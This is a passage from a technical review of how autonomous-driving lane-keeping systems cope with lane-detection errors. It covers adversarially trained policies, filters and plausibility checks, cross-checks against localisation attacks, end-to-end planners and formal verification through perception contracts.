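It is less clear that the warning made driving safer. When the errors were intermittent, the informed policy covered slightly less distance than the uninformed one. Grabowsky and colleagues interpret this as less defensive driving, but an episode ends when the car crashes, so shorter drives could also mean more collisions. The paper doesn't directly compare the two policies' collision rates.

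A lane detector couldn't provide such good information. It would have to report that the left slot currently holds the neighbouring lane's line. UFLD's cell probabilities don't show this, and high confidence did not indicate a correct lane at Mountain View. The experiment is best seen as an optimistic test of what a confidence value could achieve.

### Training against disturbed steering

At any single moment, a lane-detection error has the same effect as a steering disturbance. In the linear model, a 0.2 m offset error turns the wheels by 0.01 radians, as would a faulty steering motor that added 0.01 radians to each command. A policy trained against disturbed actions could therefore plausibly tolerate detection errors too.

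Motor and detector errors have different effects over time. When the motor pushes the car off centre, the next reading includes the new offset, so the policy can correct it. Doubling k₁ reduces the shift caused by the motor from 0.2 to 0.1 m, but the shift caused by the detector stays at 0.2 m.

Aghdasian and colleagues trained this way for snowy roads. In AR-RDPG, their feature-based method, one network removes snowflakes from the camera image and another estimates the four coefficients of the lane's centre line. The policy receives the lateral deviation, heading angle and speed, and combines them with a memory of earlier steps:

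hₜ = tanh(W_h·hₜ₋₁ + W_o·oₜ + b)

oₜ is the current observation, hₜ is the memory, and the weights W_h and W_o and the constant b are learned. The command that reaches the car is a mixture:

ãₜ = (1 − α)·μ(hₜ) + α·μ̄(hₜ)

μ is the driving policy, and μ̄ is an adversary trained to lower its reward. With α set to 0.1, the adversary contributes a tenth of each command.

The researchers also included perception errors in training by adding artificial snowflakes to the images and randomly removing lane markings on one or both sides. They then tested each policy on 50 random routes in CARLA, on a road more slippery than the one used in training.

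| Method | Memory | Disturbed actions | Root-mean-square error | Standard deviation | Implied average offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | No | No | 0.42 m | 0.22 m | 0.36 m |
| AR-DDPG | No | Yes | 0.34 m | 0.17 m | 0.29 m |
| AR-RDPG | Yes | Yes | 0.27 m | 0.14 m | 0.23 m |
| AR-CADPG (uses the image directly) | No | Yes | 0.23 m | 0.11 m | 0.20 m |

DDPG, AR-DDPG and AR-RDPG all used the same network for the centre line, so the drop of 0.08 m from DDPG to AR-DDPG is the best available estimate of the gain from disturbed-action training. The further drop of 0.07 m from AR-DDPG to AR-RDPG appears to come from memory. But the paper describes snow removal only as part of AR-RDPG, so if the other two received uncleaned images, some of the second drop comes from better perception.

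The total gain from better perception is unknown, because there was no run without snow removal and none with the true lane position. The 0.08 m is also not evidence that training with disturbed actions helps with lane-detection errors. The test road was slippery, and a policy trained this way should handle skidding better even if its lane features are perfect.

The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages, so it is approximate. The squared root-mean-square error equals the squared average error plus the squared standard deviation. For every method, most of the error was a steady offset during the drive rather than side-to-side wandering. That offset could come from the perception network or from the policy.

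The paper's error formula is also ambiguous. It defines error as the difference between a "predicted" lateral position and the true one. Aghdasian and colleagues treat the results as a measure of how well the car followed the lane, but if "predicted" refers to the perception network's estimate, the table reports perception error instead.

AR-CADPG and AR-RDPG also drove a small robot car on a track with missing lane markings, fake snow and patches of oil. AR-CADPG followed the track more steadily. Both had first been fine-tuned on real drives, and the paper gives no measurements for this test, so the test doesn't show what either kind of training contributed.

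### When two positions give the same reading

All these methods face the same limit. If two true states produce the same reading, a policy without memory must respond to both in the same way:

if O(s₁) = O(s₂), then π(· | O(s₁)) = π(· | O(s₂))

O consists of the detector and the lane-feature calculation. Choosing actions randomly doesn't avoid the problem, because the probabilities would also be the same.

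Suppose cars A and B both point along a straight lane. Car A is in the centre, and its detector correctly reports "centred". Car B is 0.4 m left of the centre, but its detector has a constant error and also reports "centred". If the policy drives straight, B stays 0.4 m left of the centre. If it steers right to bring B back to the centre, it also steers A away from it.

Training can only change how the error is divided between the two cars. A policy steers until the detected offset equals some value r, normally zero. Car A then ends up at an actual offset of r and car B at r + 0.4 m, so their offsets always differ by 0.4 m.

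| What training minimises | r | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with a correct detector | 0 m | Centred | 0.40 m left |
| Average squared error, if 10% of drives are like B's | −0.04 m | 0.04 m right | 0.36 m left |
| Largest error | −0.20 m | 0.20 m right | 0.20 m left |

On a local road, where the car has 0.285 m of room on each side, only the policy that minimises the largest error keeps both cars in their lane. On a highway, with 0.735 m of room on each side, all three policies keep both cars in their lane, and accepting a permanent 0.2 m offset has little benefit. If the detector is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, r = 0 is already the best choice and training can't improve on it.

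Memory can help a policy tell the two cars apart if their earlier readings differ, for example if B's detector correctly showed the car drifting left before jumping back to "centred". If B's detector has been wrong since the start of the drive, both cars have the same history of readings, and memory doesn't help.

Adding lane width to the policy's inputs can also separate the two cases. If B's error comes from one misplaced line, that line must be 0.8 m out of position, which makes a 3.6 m lane look 2.8 or 4.4 m wide. The policy can't detect this from offset, heading error and curvature alone. But if the detector is following two old markings, each 0.4 m to the left of its replacement, the width also looks normal. No training method can then enable the policy to detect that it is off centre, and the information has to come from another source, such as a map or a second sensor.

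## What can be changed around the policy to contain a bad lane estimate?

Engineers can check the lane estimate before the policy receives it, compare it with a second measurement, and limit what the car does with the policy's commands. Checks that use only the camera catch brief errors and badly shaped lanes, but they miss a lasting error that looks like an ordinary lane. Only an independent measurement can reveal that kind of error. Most of the closed-loop results below come from hand-designed controllers, and none comes from a policy trained by reinforcement learning to steer by a lane detector's output.

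### Does the detected lane look possible?

The simplest test checks lane width. If the detector mistakes the next line over for the left line of a 3.6 m lane, the lane appears 7.2 m wide, which is easy to reject. Smaller errors are harder to catch because real lanes vary. The margins used earlier imply a highway lane of 3.6 m and a local one of 2.7 m, so a car that drives on both might accept anything from 2.5 to 4.2 m. On the highway, a seam that pulls one detected line 0.52 m sideways produces a width of 3.08 or 4.12 m. Both widths pass, although the estimated lane centre is 0.26 m off. The test also misses errors that shift both lines equally in the same direction, because the width doesn't change.

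A width test can also reject good readings. The half-degree nose dip described earlier makes a 3.5 m lane look 4.9 m wide at 50 m, but only 3.6 m wide at 6 m. The test should therefore use the near rows, or it will raise an alarm whenever the car brakes hard.

A curvature test has similar limits. Following the false bend in the earlier seam example, which has a radius of 220 m, would require a sideways acceleration of 2.8 m/s² at 25 m/s. A car can manage that, so a test that rejects only impossible bends would accept this one. A stricter test checks whether a bend detected 50 m ahead is there when the car reaches that point, but at this speed the check takes two seconds.

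Software can also build the limit into the curve fit. In *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision*, Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger (2025) fitted a track's centre line with a curve whose curvature could not exceed a set value. They tested it on images recorded from a small car on a laboratory track 1 m wide. For each estimate, they took the largest gap between the estimated and real centre lines. In the raw measurements, this gap averaged 15 cm and reached 1.5 m. Fitting cut the worst case to 29 cm but the average only to 14 cm.

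Plain smoothing did worse in their simulated tests. Smoothing the points before calculating curvature made the curvature more accurate but increased the worst gap from 8.1 to 17.4 cm.

A jump test compares each reading with a prediction from the previous one. A limit of 10 cm catches the 26 cm jump when the detector first follows the seam, since the car moves only a few centimetres sideways between images. The software then needs a substitute for the rejected reading. Repeating the last reading is risky, as the dropout example showed, so the software should predict the car's position from its speed and steering. That prediction gets worse with time, so eventually the software has to accept the detector's reading again. If the detector is still following the seam, the error then reaches the policy. The test also never catches an error that grows by only 1 cm per image.

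### What a filter stops and what it lets through

A simple temporal filter passes on the median, or middle value, of the last five offset readings. At 20 images per second, it has these effects:

| What happens | Latest reading | Filter output |
|---|---|---|
| One image is wrong by 0.26 m | 0.26 m error, once | No error |
| The 0.26 m error lasts a second | 0.26 m error | 0.26 m error from the third wrong image on |
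| The error grows by 0.2 m per second for two seconds | 0.40 m error | 0.38 m error |
| The detector is right and the car moves sideways at 0.5 m/s | Correct | 5 cm out of date |

The filter removes the single bad image but hardly reduces the slow drift, because each wrong reading in the drift is close to the ones around it. It also delays correct readings by 0.1 seconds, almost half the delay that the policy in the earlier linear model can tolerate at 25 m/s.

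A Kalman filter avoids much of this delay by using the weighted average described earlier, which combines the new reading with a position predicted from the car's motion. But the usual version is designed for errors that are independent from one image to the next and average zero. If each new reading has a weight of 0.2, a constant error moves the filter's estimate 89% of the way to the wrong position within ten images, or half a second.

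Engineers can also smooth the steering command itself. *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) did this for one hand-designed and two learned driving agents in the CARLA simulator. Every 0.1 seconds, the new steering command was 10% of what the agent requested plus 90% of the previous command. A request that lasts one step therefore moves the command only a tenth of the way to the requested value, but a request that persists moves it 90% of the way after 2.2 seconds.

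Adding this much smoothing to an already trained policy would be dangerous. It would make the policy in the linear model unstable. At 25 m/s, the car's swings start to grow when the steering takes longer than about 0.48 seconds to complete 63% of a change, and with this smoothing it takes about 0.95 seconds. Wu and colleagues trained their agents with the smoothing in place, so the agents could learn to request stronger corrections.

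### A second network that checks each line

In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021), Xu, Ju and Wagner built a small network, separate from the detector, that checks whether each detected line is real. The software fits a curve to the line, cuts a narrow strip of the image along it and straightens the strip, so that all lines look roughly alike whatever their bend or distance. The network, which has three layers, then classifies the strip as real or fake. They trained it on marked lines from TuSimple and on false curves that start on a real line and then veer away.

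The check was tested on still images with a lane detector called LaneNet. In one attack, small changes to every pixel made LaneNet report whatever lines the attacker chose. In two others, the attacker could change only a square patch. The check caught 96% of fake lines in the whole-image attack (90% when the attacker also tried to fool the check) and about 98% or more in the patch attacks. It wrongly rejected about 4% to 5% of real lines and added 10% to the processing time.

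Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the check less sensitive, but it then misses more fake lines. The table gives the share missed at four false-alarm rates.

| Attack | 1% of real lines rejected | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, aimed only at the detector | 16.0% | 7.5% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Whole image, also aimed at the check | 49.6% | 21.0% | 8.2% | 4.8% |
| Fixed patch, also aimed at the check | 7.1% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
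| Patch that shrinks with distance, also aimed at the check | 9.9% | 5.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

A 4% false-alarm rate is high for driving. With two lines and 20 images per second, the check would reject about 1.6 real lines every second. Requiring three rejections in a row would reduce this to about one every six and a half minutes if the mistakes were independent, but they probably aren't, because successive images show nearly the same stretch of road.

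The patch results may also be too favourable. Xu and colleagues used the attacker's target line, rather than the line LaneNet reported, to cut out the strip. The patches were also far smaller than the 36 m patch in the later tests on UFLD, and they bent LaneNet's lines only nearby. No controller or policy steered a car in this study.

The check looks for paint, so it should catch a line that UFLD places on bare road. It would probably accept real paint that belongs to another lane, which is what Autopilot followed at Mountain View. It could also reject a correct line that UFLD inferred behind a truck, because the strip would show the truck.

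### Comparing the camera with another position source

Lane detection can serve as a cross-check on a car's estimated position. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, used it to protect cars that locate themselves on a detailed map by combining satellite positioning, a laser scanner and motion sensors. An attacker who transmits false satellite signals can push the combined estimate sideways. The controller then steers the opposite way to correct a deviation that doesn't exist.

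Their system, LD³, compares this estimate with the car's position between the detected lane lines. On recorded drives, it detected every attack before the car would have touched a line and raised no false alarms. The result covers one known method of attack and a limited set of recordings. Shen and colleagues also ran LD³ in closed loop with the conventional driving programs Apollo and Autoware, using a simulator and a full-sized test vehicle.

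A check based only on the car's motion performed much worse. Shen and colleagues adapted one designed for drones and small robots, which predicts position from the control commands. Its results were close to random guessing, partly because a sideways error of less than half a metre can take a car out of its lane. A policy that steers by lane features has the same difficulty with slow drift.

The software can also use the map position to check the lane detector. This requires a position accurate to within a few tens of centimetres, which ordinary satellite positioning doesn't reliably provide. If the two estimates differ by 0.4 m, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong, so the software needs either a third source or a response that is safe whichever estimate is wrong.

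LD³ depends on its two sources, a map-based estimate and the lane lines that the camera detects, failing separately. The map-based estimate does not use the detected lines, and Shen and colleagues assume that nobody attacks both sources at once. Missing lane lines were rarely a problem, since only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal on a stretch without markings.

Other pairs of sources can fail for the same reason. Two networks that use the same camera can both fail in glare or behind a dirty lens. Snow can hide the paint from the camera and disturb the laser scanner. If road workers have moved a lane but its old lines are still visible, an outdated map will match the detector's mistake.

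Even a small overlap between the detector's failures and the check's failures can make undetected errors much more common. Suppose a detector is wrong 1% of the time and the check misses 1% of those errors. If the failures are independent, an undetected error is present 0.01% of the time. If a shared cause disables the check in a tenth of the detector's failures, that figure rises to about 0.11%, roughly eleven times as much.

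### Controllers that allow for error

A controller can also plan for several possible lanes instead of relying on one. Trisovic and colleagues extended MPC, a hand-designed control method, to do this. At each step, their controller randomly varies the curvature of the estimated centre line and keeps only the versions that stay within 10 cm of the original. It then looks for one steering plan that would keep the car on the track in every remaining version.

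The method was tested on a simulated miniature car, on a track with 25 cm of room on each side of the centre line. Over ten laps with a single estimated centre line, the car deviated by at most 22.6 cm and by 4.4 cm on average. With ten possible centre lines, these figures fell to 17.6 cm and 3.4 cm. On a second track, allowing for error with five centre lines reduced speed by less than 2%. The calculation took up to 24 milliseconds on a small onboard computer, within the 33 milliseconds available.

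Trisovic and colleagues found the smallest worst-case deviation when the alternatives could differ by up to 10 cm, but that result depends on a single moment in ten laps. The average of each lap's largest deviation was lowest with a 20 cm limit, so the best setting is uncertain. The researchers offer no formal safety guarantee.

The method also covers only some lane errors. All the alternative centre lines start at the same point and in the same direction, then bend differently. None is shifted sideways along its whole length, so the plan does not account for a constant offset error.

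Software around a learned policy could use a vehicle model to predict where the policy's steering would take the car in each possible lane, and slow the car if it would leave any of them. The policy would not need retraining, but it might then face speeds that were rare in its training.

Offset-free control addresses a different problem, a steady force or model error that keeps the car off its path. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* estimates this disturbance from the difference between predicted and measured movement, then steers against it. In simulation at 20 m/s, this reduced a hand-designed controller's largest offset in bends from about 0.5 m to 0.02 m. The sharper bend had a radius of 12.5 m, which at that speed requires a lateral acceleration of more than three times gravity. The simplified tyre model allows this, but ordinary tyres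 don't have enough grip, so a real car would not achieve these offsets under the same conditions.

An integral term, which steers in proportion to accumulated error, works on the same principle. In the linear model, it has these effects on where the car settles:

| Constant fault | Without integral term | With integral term |
|---|---|---|
| Steering motor adds 0.6° to the left | Detector reads 0.2 m left; car is 0.2 m left | Detector reads 0; car is centred |
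| Detector reads 0.2 m too far left | Detector reads 0; car is 0.2 m right | Detector reads 0; car is 0.2 m right |

The integral term can act on the motor fault because that fault produces a measured error. With the detector fault, the integral term only holds the car in the wrong place against wind and road slope, because the measured error is zero once the car has settled.

The offset-free controller has this limit built into its equations, which allow a disturbance to change the car's movement but not the camera's readings, apart from random noise. The paper also describes a controller for autonomous buses that estimates constant errors in heading, curvature and steering input, but not in lateral position.

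The tests with added noise don't fill this gap, because the noise averaged zero and was proportional to each reading, so it disappeared when the car was centred. Even so, the car left its lane when the added noise reached about 2%, on top of the vision network's own errors. This may be because the controller treats unexpected readings as a change in the road's curvature and steers accordingly.

### Limiting the steering, slowing down and stopping

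Limiting how fast the front wheels can change angle reduces the effect of single-frame errors but helps much less with lasting ones. Suppose the software limits that change to 0.5° per second. If a false lane repeatedly causes left steering commands at 25 m/s, the car still moves 0.735 m sideways in 1.3 seconds, and the same limit slows the correction afterwards. Such a limit would have made little difference at Mountain View, where the steering command was small.

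Slowing down gives the other measures more time. With a fixed steering error, halving the speed doubles the time until the car leaves its lane. The 0.66 seconds calculated earlier for 25 m/s becomes 1.3 seconds at 12.5 m/s, and the delay the policy can tolerate rises from 0.21 to 0.42 seconds. Slowing down doesn't change where the car settles under a constant detector error.

Driver takeover is too slow for many failures. The successful road patches took effect well within the average reaction time of 2.5 seconds. Slow drift gives the driver more time. If the detected centre drifts by 0.2 m per second and the car follows it, the car touches the line after 3.7 seconds. A cross-check that raises an alarm when the estimates disagree by 0.2 m leaves the driver 2.7 seconds to react, which is barely enough even for someone watching the road.

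A car without a driver needs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, a way of stopping as safely as the situation allows. Shen and colleagues chose to stop in the current lane because a longer drive to a better place would give the attacker more time. The car still has to steer while it brakes, and braking from 25 m/s at 3 m/s² takes 8.3 seconds and 104 m. During the stop, LD³ combines both position estimates and gives less weight to the one that would move the car sideways more aggressively. In the tests on recorded drives, the car always stopped without straddling a line.

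If the lane detector is a car's only source of position, the car has to make that stop using the faulty estimate or a prediction that soon becomes unreliable. A car that stops in a traffic lane may also be hit from behind, so a false alarm can cause an accident.

A check's false-alarm rate determines what it may trigger. At 20 images per second, a check runs 72,000 times an hour. If it wrongly stopped the car on one image in 100,000, the car would stop about every 1.4 hours. Limiting false stops to one in 1,000 hours would require no more than one false alarm in 72 million images. The 4% rate of Xu and colleagues is acceptable for a check that briefly ignores one line, but not for one that stops the car.

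Warnings to the driver have smaller drawbacks, but they quickly become less useful if most are false. If real failures occur once in 1,000 hours and false warnings once an hour, drivers get about 1,000 false warnings for every real one and will probably start to ignore them.

### Does removing the lane features remove the problem?

Removing the lane features avoids some errors, but a policy that works directly from images can still choose a path out of the lane. Openpilot has used both designs. In the 2020 patch attacks, its MPC followed detected lane lines. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, Cinque, in which a neural network plans the path from recent camera images and also outputs an estimate of the vehicle ahead.

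Gao and colleagues adapted Cinque using imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, and called the result Lao Siji. They tested it in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes from recordings. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 m from its route. Otherwise, the score depends on the car's progress.

| Version | Average score | Scenes scoring zero, of 433 | Left the road or route | Front collision | Other |
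|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openpilot as shipped | 0.377 | 247 | 132 | 38 | 77 |
| After training on human recordings | 0.766 | 91 | 56 | 15 | 20 |
| After closed-loop training (Lao Siji) | 0.907 | 35 | 16 | 15 | 4 |

Not all of the 132 scenes in which the shipped version left the road or route involve a misread lane. That version receives no planned route and can't turn at junctions. The reconstructed images may also have impaired its driving, since four other planners not trained in the simulator scored zero in at least half of the scenes.

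Most of the gain from closed-loop training came from recovery examples. Gao and colleagues let their policy, Lao Siji, drive and kept the positions it drifted into. They then used a map to calculate a path back. Leaving these examples out of the final training lowered the score by 0.117. The team chose its training method using the same 433 scenes that produced the final score, so that score may be somewhat optimistic. In HUGSIM, a simulator not used for training, Lao Siji scored 0.927 for staying on the drivable area, compared with 0.962 for the best model.

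Rules around the learned policy also made a large difference. A software layer kept the planned path but limited the speed based on how sharp the bend was and how far away the vehicle ahead was. Without the limit for the vehicle ahead, the number of scenes with front collisions rose from 15 to 76. When the simulator's controller received the raw plan instead, the average score fell from 0.908 to 0.785 and the car spun in 32 scenes. These rules mainly control speed, so they would not correct a smooth path that leads into the wrong lane.

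A learned path can't have a line in the wrong slot or a curve fit distorted by one distant point. But the earlier tests on systems without a separate lane detector showed that misleading roads can still cause failures.

Without separate lane features, engineers lose some ability to find the cause of a failure. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that the failures of modular systems are relatively easy to interpret, although the connections between modules are brittle. With separate lane features, an engineer can check the lane width, compare the offset with a map, or replace the detected values with the true ones and run the policy again. A planned path has no lane width to check, and if it moves half a metre left, the network may have misread the lane or may be avoiding a parked car.

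Guan and colleagues point out that many modern end-to-end systems keep some structured intermediate results, so the loss is only partial. An engineer can also compare a planned path with a map. But if a network reports lane lines only as an extra output, correct lines don't prove that the path is right, because the planner may not use them.

### Which design copes best with disturbed steering?

Wu and colleagues compared three designs, but they disturbed only the steering, not perception. The modular agent was CARLA's autopilot, which follows a planned path with a hand-designed feedback controller. The other two agents were learned policies. The end-to-end agent received images in which the simulator had labelled every object, and the feature-fused agent received eight inputs, including the direction to the next point on the path and three measures of heading deviation.

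The modular, end-to-end and feature-fused agents all had to overtake six slower cars at 16 m/s. A separately trained attacker added errors to their steering during overtaking to cause side collisions. The modular agent coped well with small disturbances but badly with large ones. The end-to-end agent was less precise in normal driving and under small disturbances but withstood large ones better. The feature-fused agent stayed stable until disturbances reached a certain size, then got sharply worse. It trained in 100,000 steps, a third as many as the end-to-end agent needed.

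An earlier paper by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, compared the modular and end-to-end designs and found that the modular agent followed its path more accurately under attack. They credit its feedback controller, which quickly corrects deviations from the path. The end-to-end agent's reward combined several goals, so the agent could trade some steering precision for speed.

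These rankings don't show which design copes best with a bad lane estimate, because all the agents received accurate information about the road. When the attacker pushed the car off its path, the next observation showed the deviation. A constant lane-detection error hides the deviation it causes, so the feedback that helped the modular agent would hold the car in the wrong position.

Wu and colleagues propose a defence with the same limitation. It compares the car's movement with a vehicle model's prediction and activates a learned correction when the two disagree. This cut path deviation under attack by 78%. With a false lane estimate, however, the car would move as commanded, so the correction would stay off.

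## Can limits on detection error guarantee safe driving?

A limit on detection error can guarantee that a car stays in its lane, but only while the error remains within the limit. So far, researchers have checked that it does so on samples of images but have not proved it for every road. The proofs described here cover hand-designed controllers, not policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### The form of the argument

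In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers first state which errors they assume the detector can make. They then prove that the controller keeps the car in its lane for any sequence of those errors. This guarantees that the system is safe as long as the detector makes no other errors.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe a formal version called a perception contract. The contract M gives a set of permitted readings M(x) for each true state x, and it has to meet two conditions:

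conformance: h(x, env) ∈ M(x), for every x in R and every environment env considered

correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R, for every x in R and every y in M(x)

Here h is the detector, g is the controller and f gives the vehicle's next state. R is a set of safe states, such as all positions within 0.3 m of the lane centre. Correctness means that a car in R is still in R one step later, so it never leaves. Engineers can prove correctness without camera images because it concerns only the controller and the vehicle. The conformance condition contains all the uncertainty about the neural network.

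### From an error bound to a distance from the lane centre

Suppose that after each image the controller removes a fraction α of the detected offset, and that wind or road slope pushes the car sideways by a small amount w:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − α(eₜ + bₜ) + wₜ

As before, e is the true offset and b is the detector's error. If b never exceeds B in either direction and w never exceeds W, a car within E of the centre satisfies:

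|eₜ₊₁| ≤ (1 − α)E + αB + W

The right-hand side is no larger than E when E is at least B + W/α. With α = 0.1, W = 1 cm and B = 0.2 m, the smallest such E is 0.3 m, so a car that starts within 0.3 m of the centre stays within that distance.

The same formula gives the largest error the car can tolerate. B can be up to 0.635 m on a highway, where the car has 0.735 m of room, but only 0.185 m on a local road, where it has 0.285 m. The road seam that moved the estimated lane centre by 0.26 m in earlier examples is within the highway limit but exceeds the local one. Mistaking a neighbouring line for the car's own moves the centre by 1.8 m, which exceeds both limits.

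A real car has to turn before it moves sideways, so heading errors matter too. In the earlier linear model, offset errors of up to 0.2 m and heading errors of up to 1° can move an initially centred car by at most 0.42 m, however the errors vary over time. This is 1 cm more than the same errors cause when they are constant. The bound guarantees safety on the highway but not on the local road.

### Calculating how much error a controller tolerates

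*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to a simulated electric car. LaneNet supplied the offset and heading error to a Stanley controller, a hand-designed formula that sets the steering angle to the heading error plus a term that grows with the offset.

One study divided the car's possible positions and headings, up to 1.2 m from the lane centre and 15° from the lane direction, into cells of, for example, 0.3 m by 3°. In each cell, the researchers ran LaneNet on at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear formula that predicts its typical reading from the car's true state, including any regular bias. An optimisation program then found the smallest departure from the typical reading that would make the controller break the safety requirement, so any smaller departure is safe. Finally,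 CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, verified the controller code and vehicle model for these sets of safe readings.

With the finest division, more than 90% of LaneNet's readings fell inside the safe sets in several cells, but hardly any did in a band of cells running through the lane centre. Even if only 10% fell outside, that would mean two such readings a second at 20 images per second.

Most of that gap arises because Hsieh and colleagues required a combined measure of offset and heading error never to grow from one step to the next. In the one-dimensional example without wind, the equivalent rule would allow a detection error of 0.3 m when the car is 0.3 m off centre, but none when it is centred. If the car only had to stay within 0.735 m of the centre, a single reading taken at the centre could be wrong by more than 7 m.

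Hsieh and colleagues consider the gap around the centre less of a problem, because the car is well placed there. But a lane-keeping car spends most of its time there, and a large error can start a departure. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against treating the share of safe readings as the probability that the system is safe, since they sampled positions and conditions evenly rather than in proportion to how often a real car would meet them.

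In a later version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues expect fully formal verification of perception models to remain difficult for the foreseeable future. Their sets are "approximate" because they are proved safe for the controller but only approximately match the detector.

In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm that constructs contracts automatically. They applied it to a lane-tracking vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows, and report that the contracts also fitted test images collected while the systems were running.

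Other work looks for the conditions in which a contract holds. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) did this for an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates, and found that a low sun could make the system unsafe. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended contracts from proving that a system stays within a boundary to proving that it also converges to its intended path. For a lane-keeping car, the equivalent result would be a list of lighting, weather and road types in which the proof applies.

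### Building a probabilistic model from measured errors

A contract treats every permitted error as equally possible. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead used measured error frequencies to calculate the probability of failure. They studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the distance from the line and the heading error, the same two quantities that many lane-keeping systems estimate.

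The model divides distances into five classes and headings into three. TaxiNet's answers were compared with the truth on 11,108 images to produce a confusion matrix, which counts how often TaxiNet read each true class as each possible class. For example, TaxiNet read 4,748 of the 7,035 images with a straight heading correctly, so the model gives a correct reading of a straight heading a probability of 0.675. These probabilities replace the camera and the network in the model. The controller is a short table of rules that chooses left, right or straight.

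According to the published probabilities, when the model aircraft is centred and straight, it still turns in 39% of steps, usually because TaxiNet reads the straight heading as pointing left and the controller turns right. Once the aircraft points right, TaxiNet reads its heading as left 10.7% of the time, and a second right turn can take it past the 35° limit. Multiplying the probabilities along these paths gives about a 1% chance of exceeding the limit within two steps. The model is very coarse, since two turns in the same direction are enough to fail, so this figure should not be read as the risk to a real aircraft.

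PRISM, a program that computes such probabilities, analysed 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. But the tool that calculated confidence intervals to account for uncertainty in the measured frequencies could not analyse more than four steps within two hours.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the mix of images does not change over time and that the test images are independent samples from that mix. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes the assumption of a single mix by building a separate error model for each environmental condition. A lane-keeping analysis could then use different error rates for rain and sunshine, if both have been measured.

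### Proving stability when detection sometimes fails

The confusion-matrix model doesn't represent how long a failure lasts. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model failure duration by letting perception switch at random between working and failed states, with Gaussian noise in both. They then test whether the average squared deviation stays bounded.

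The idea is easiest to follow with one number. Suppose the car's deviation shrinks at a rate s while the detector works and grows at a rate g while it has failed. Failures begin q₁ times per second of working time and end q₀ times per second of failed time. The system passes the test if there are positive weights P₁ and P₀ for which:

working: −2sP₁ + q₁(P₀ − P₁) < 0

failed: 2gP₀ + q₀(P₁ − P₀) < 0

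The weights measure how serious a deviation is in each state, and they are larger during a failure. The two conditions require the weighted squared deviation to fall on average. The table uses s = g = 1 per second, so a deviation grows by a factor of 2.7 in each second of failure.

| Failures begin (q₁) | Failures end (q₀) | Share of time failed | Average failure | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
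| 0.5 per second | 4 per second | 11% | 0.25 s | Yes |
| 3 per second | 4 per second | 43% | 0.25 s | No |
| 0.125 per second | 1 per second | 11% | 1 s | No |

The rates in the upper two rows come from Yan and colleagues' simulations of one car following another. Failures are easier to handle in their system than in this example, because the controller still receives the relative speed when it loses the distance. Their controller kept a stable distance at both failure rates. At the higher rate, when the leading car changed speed, all three comparison controllers, including a learning-based one, failed to keep a stable distance.

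Yan and colleagues also include a bias in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, but it doesn't appear in their stability test. The bias only enlarges the remaining deviation, much as a constant error shifted the car in the earlier linear model. In their simulation, perception was missing 40% of the time, but each failure lasted only 0.03 seconds on average.

Proving that the car is stable doesn't prove that it stays in its lane. If the proof limits the root-mean-square deviation to 0.2 m but doesn't establish how deviations are distributed, the car could still be more than 0.735 m from the centre up to 7.4% of the time (0.2² / 0.735²).

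Both papers also let the controller use different gains when perception fails, which requires the system to detect the failure. This is reasonable when a detector returns no lines, but it doesn't work when the detector mistakes a road seam for a lane line with high confidence. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in the first paper that their failure rates must be known in advance, although these may vary with weather, traffic and light.

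### Do the proofs cover a neural policy?

None of these three proofs does.

| Study | Assumption about perception | Result | What steers or controls speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | Every reading lies in a stated set | Tracking error doesn't grow | Stanley controller |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Measured error rates stay the same | Probability of failure | Table of rules |
| Yan and colleagues | Failure rates are known | Average squared deviation is bounded | Linear feedback |

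The probabilistic method would be the easiest to extend. If a policy receives only a few discrete classes, engineers can run it once on each combination and record its actions in a table. The five-state lane follower described earlier, trained with reinforcement learning, is already such a table.

For a policy with continuous inputs, engineers would need reachability analysis, which calculates every state the car could reach from a given set of starting states. This is easier for policies that steer by lane features, because they have fewer inputs than policies that steer by images. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that closed-loop proofs exist for systems with a few sensor readings but become intractable when the input is an image. Splitting three lane features and speed into 20 intervals each gives 160,000 combinations to check, and halving the width of the intervals raises that to 2.56 million.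 The image-based Duckietown policy has 3,072 inputs, so even two intervals per input would give 2^3,072 combinations, far too many to check.

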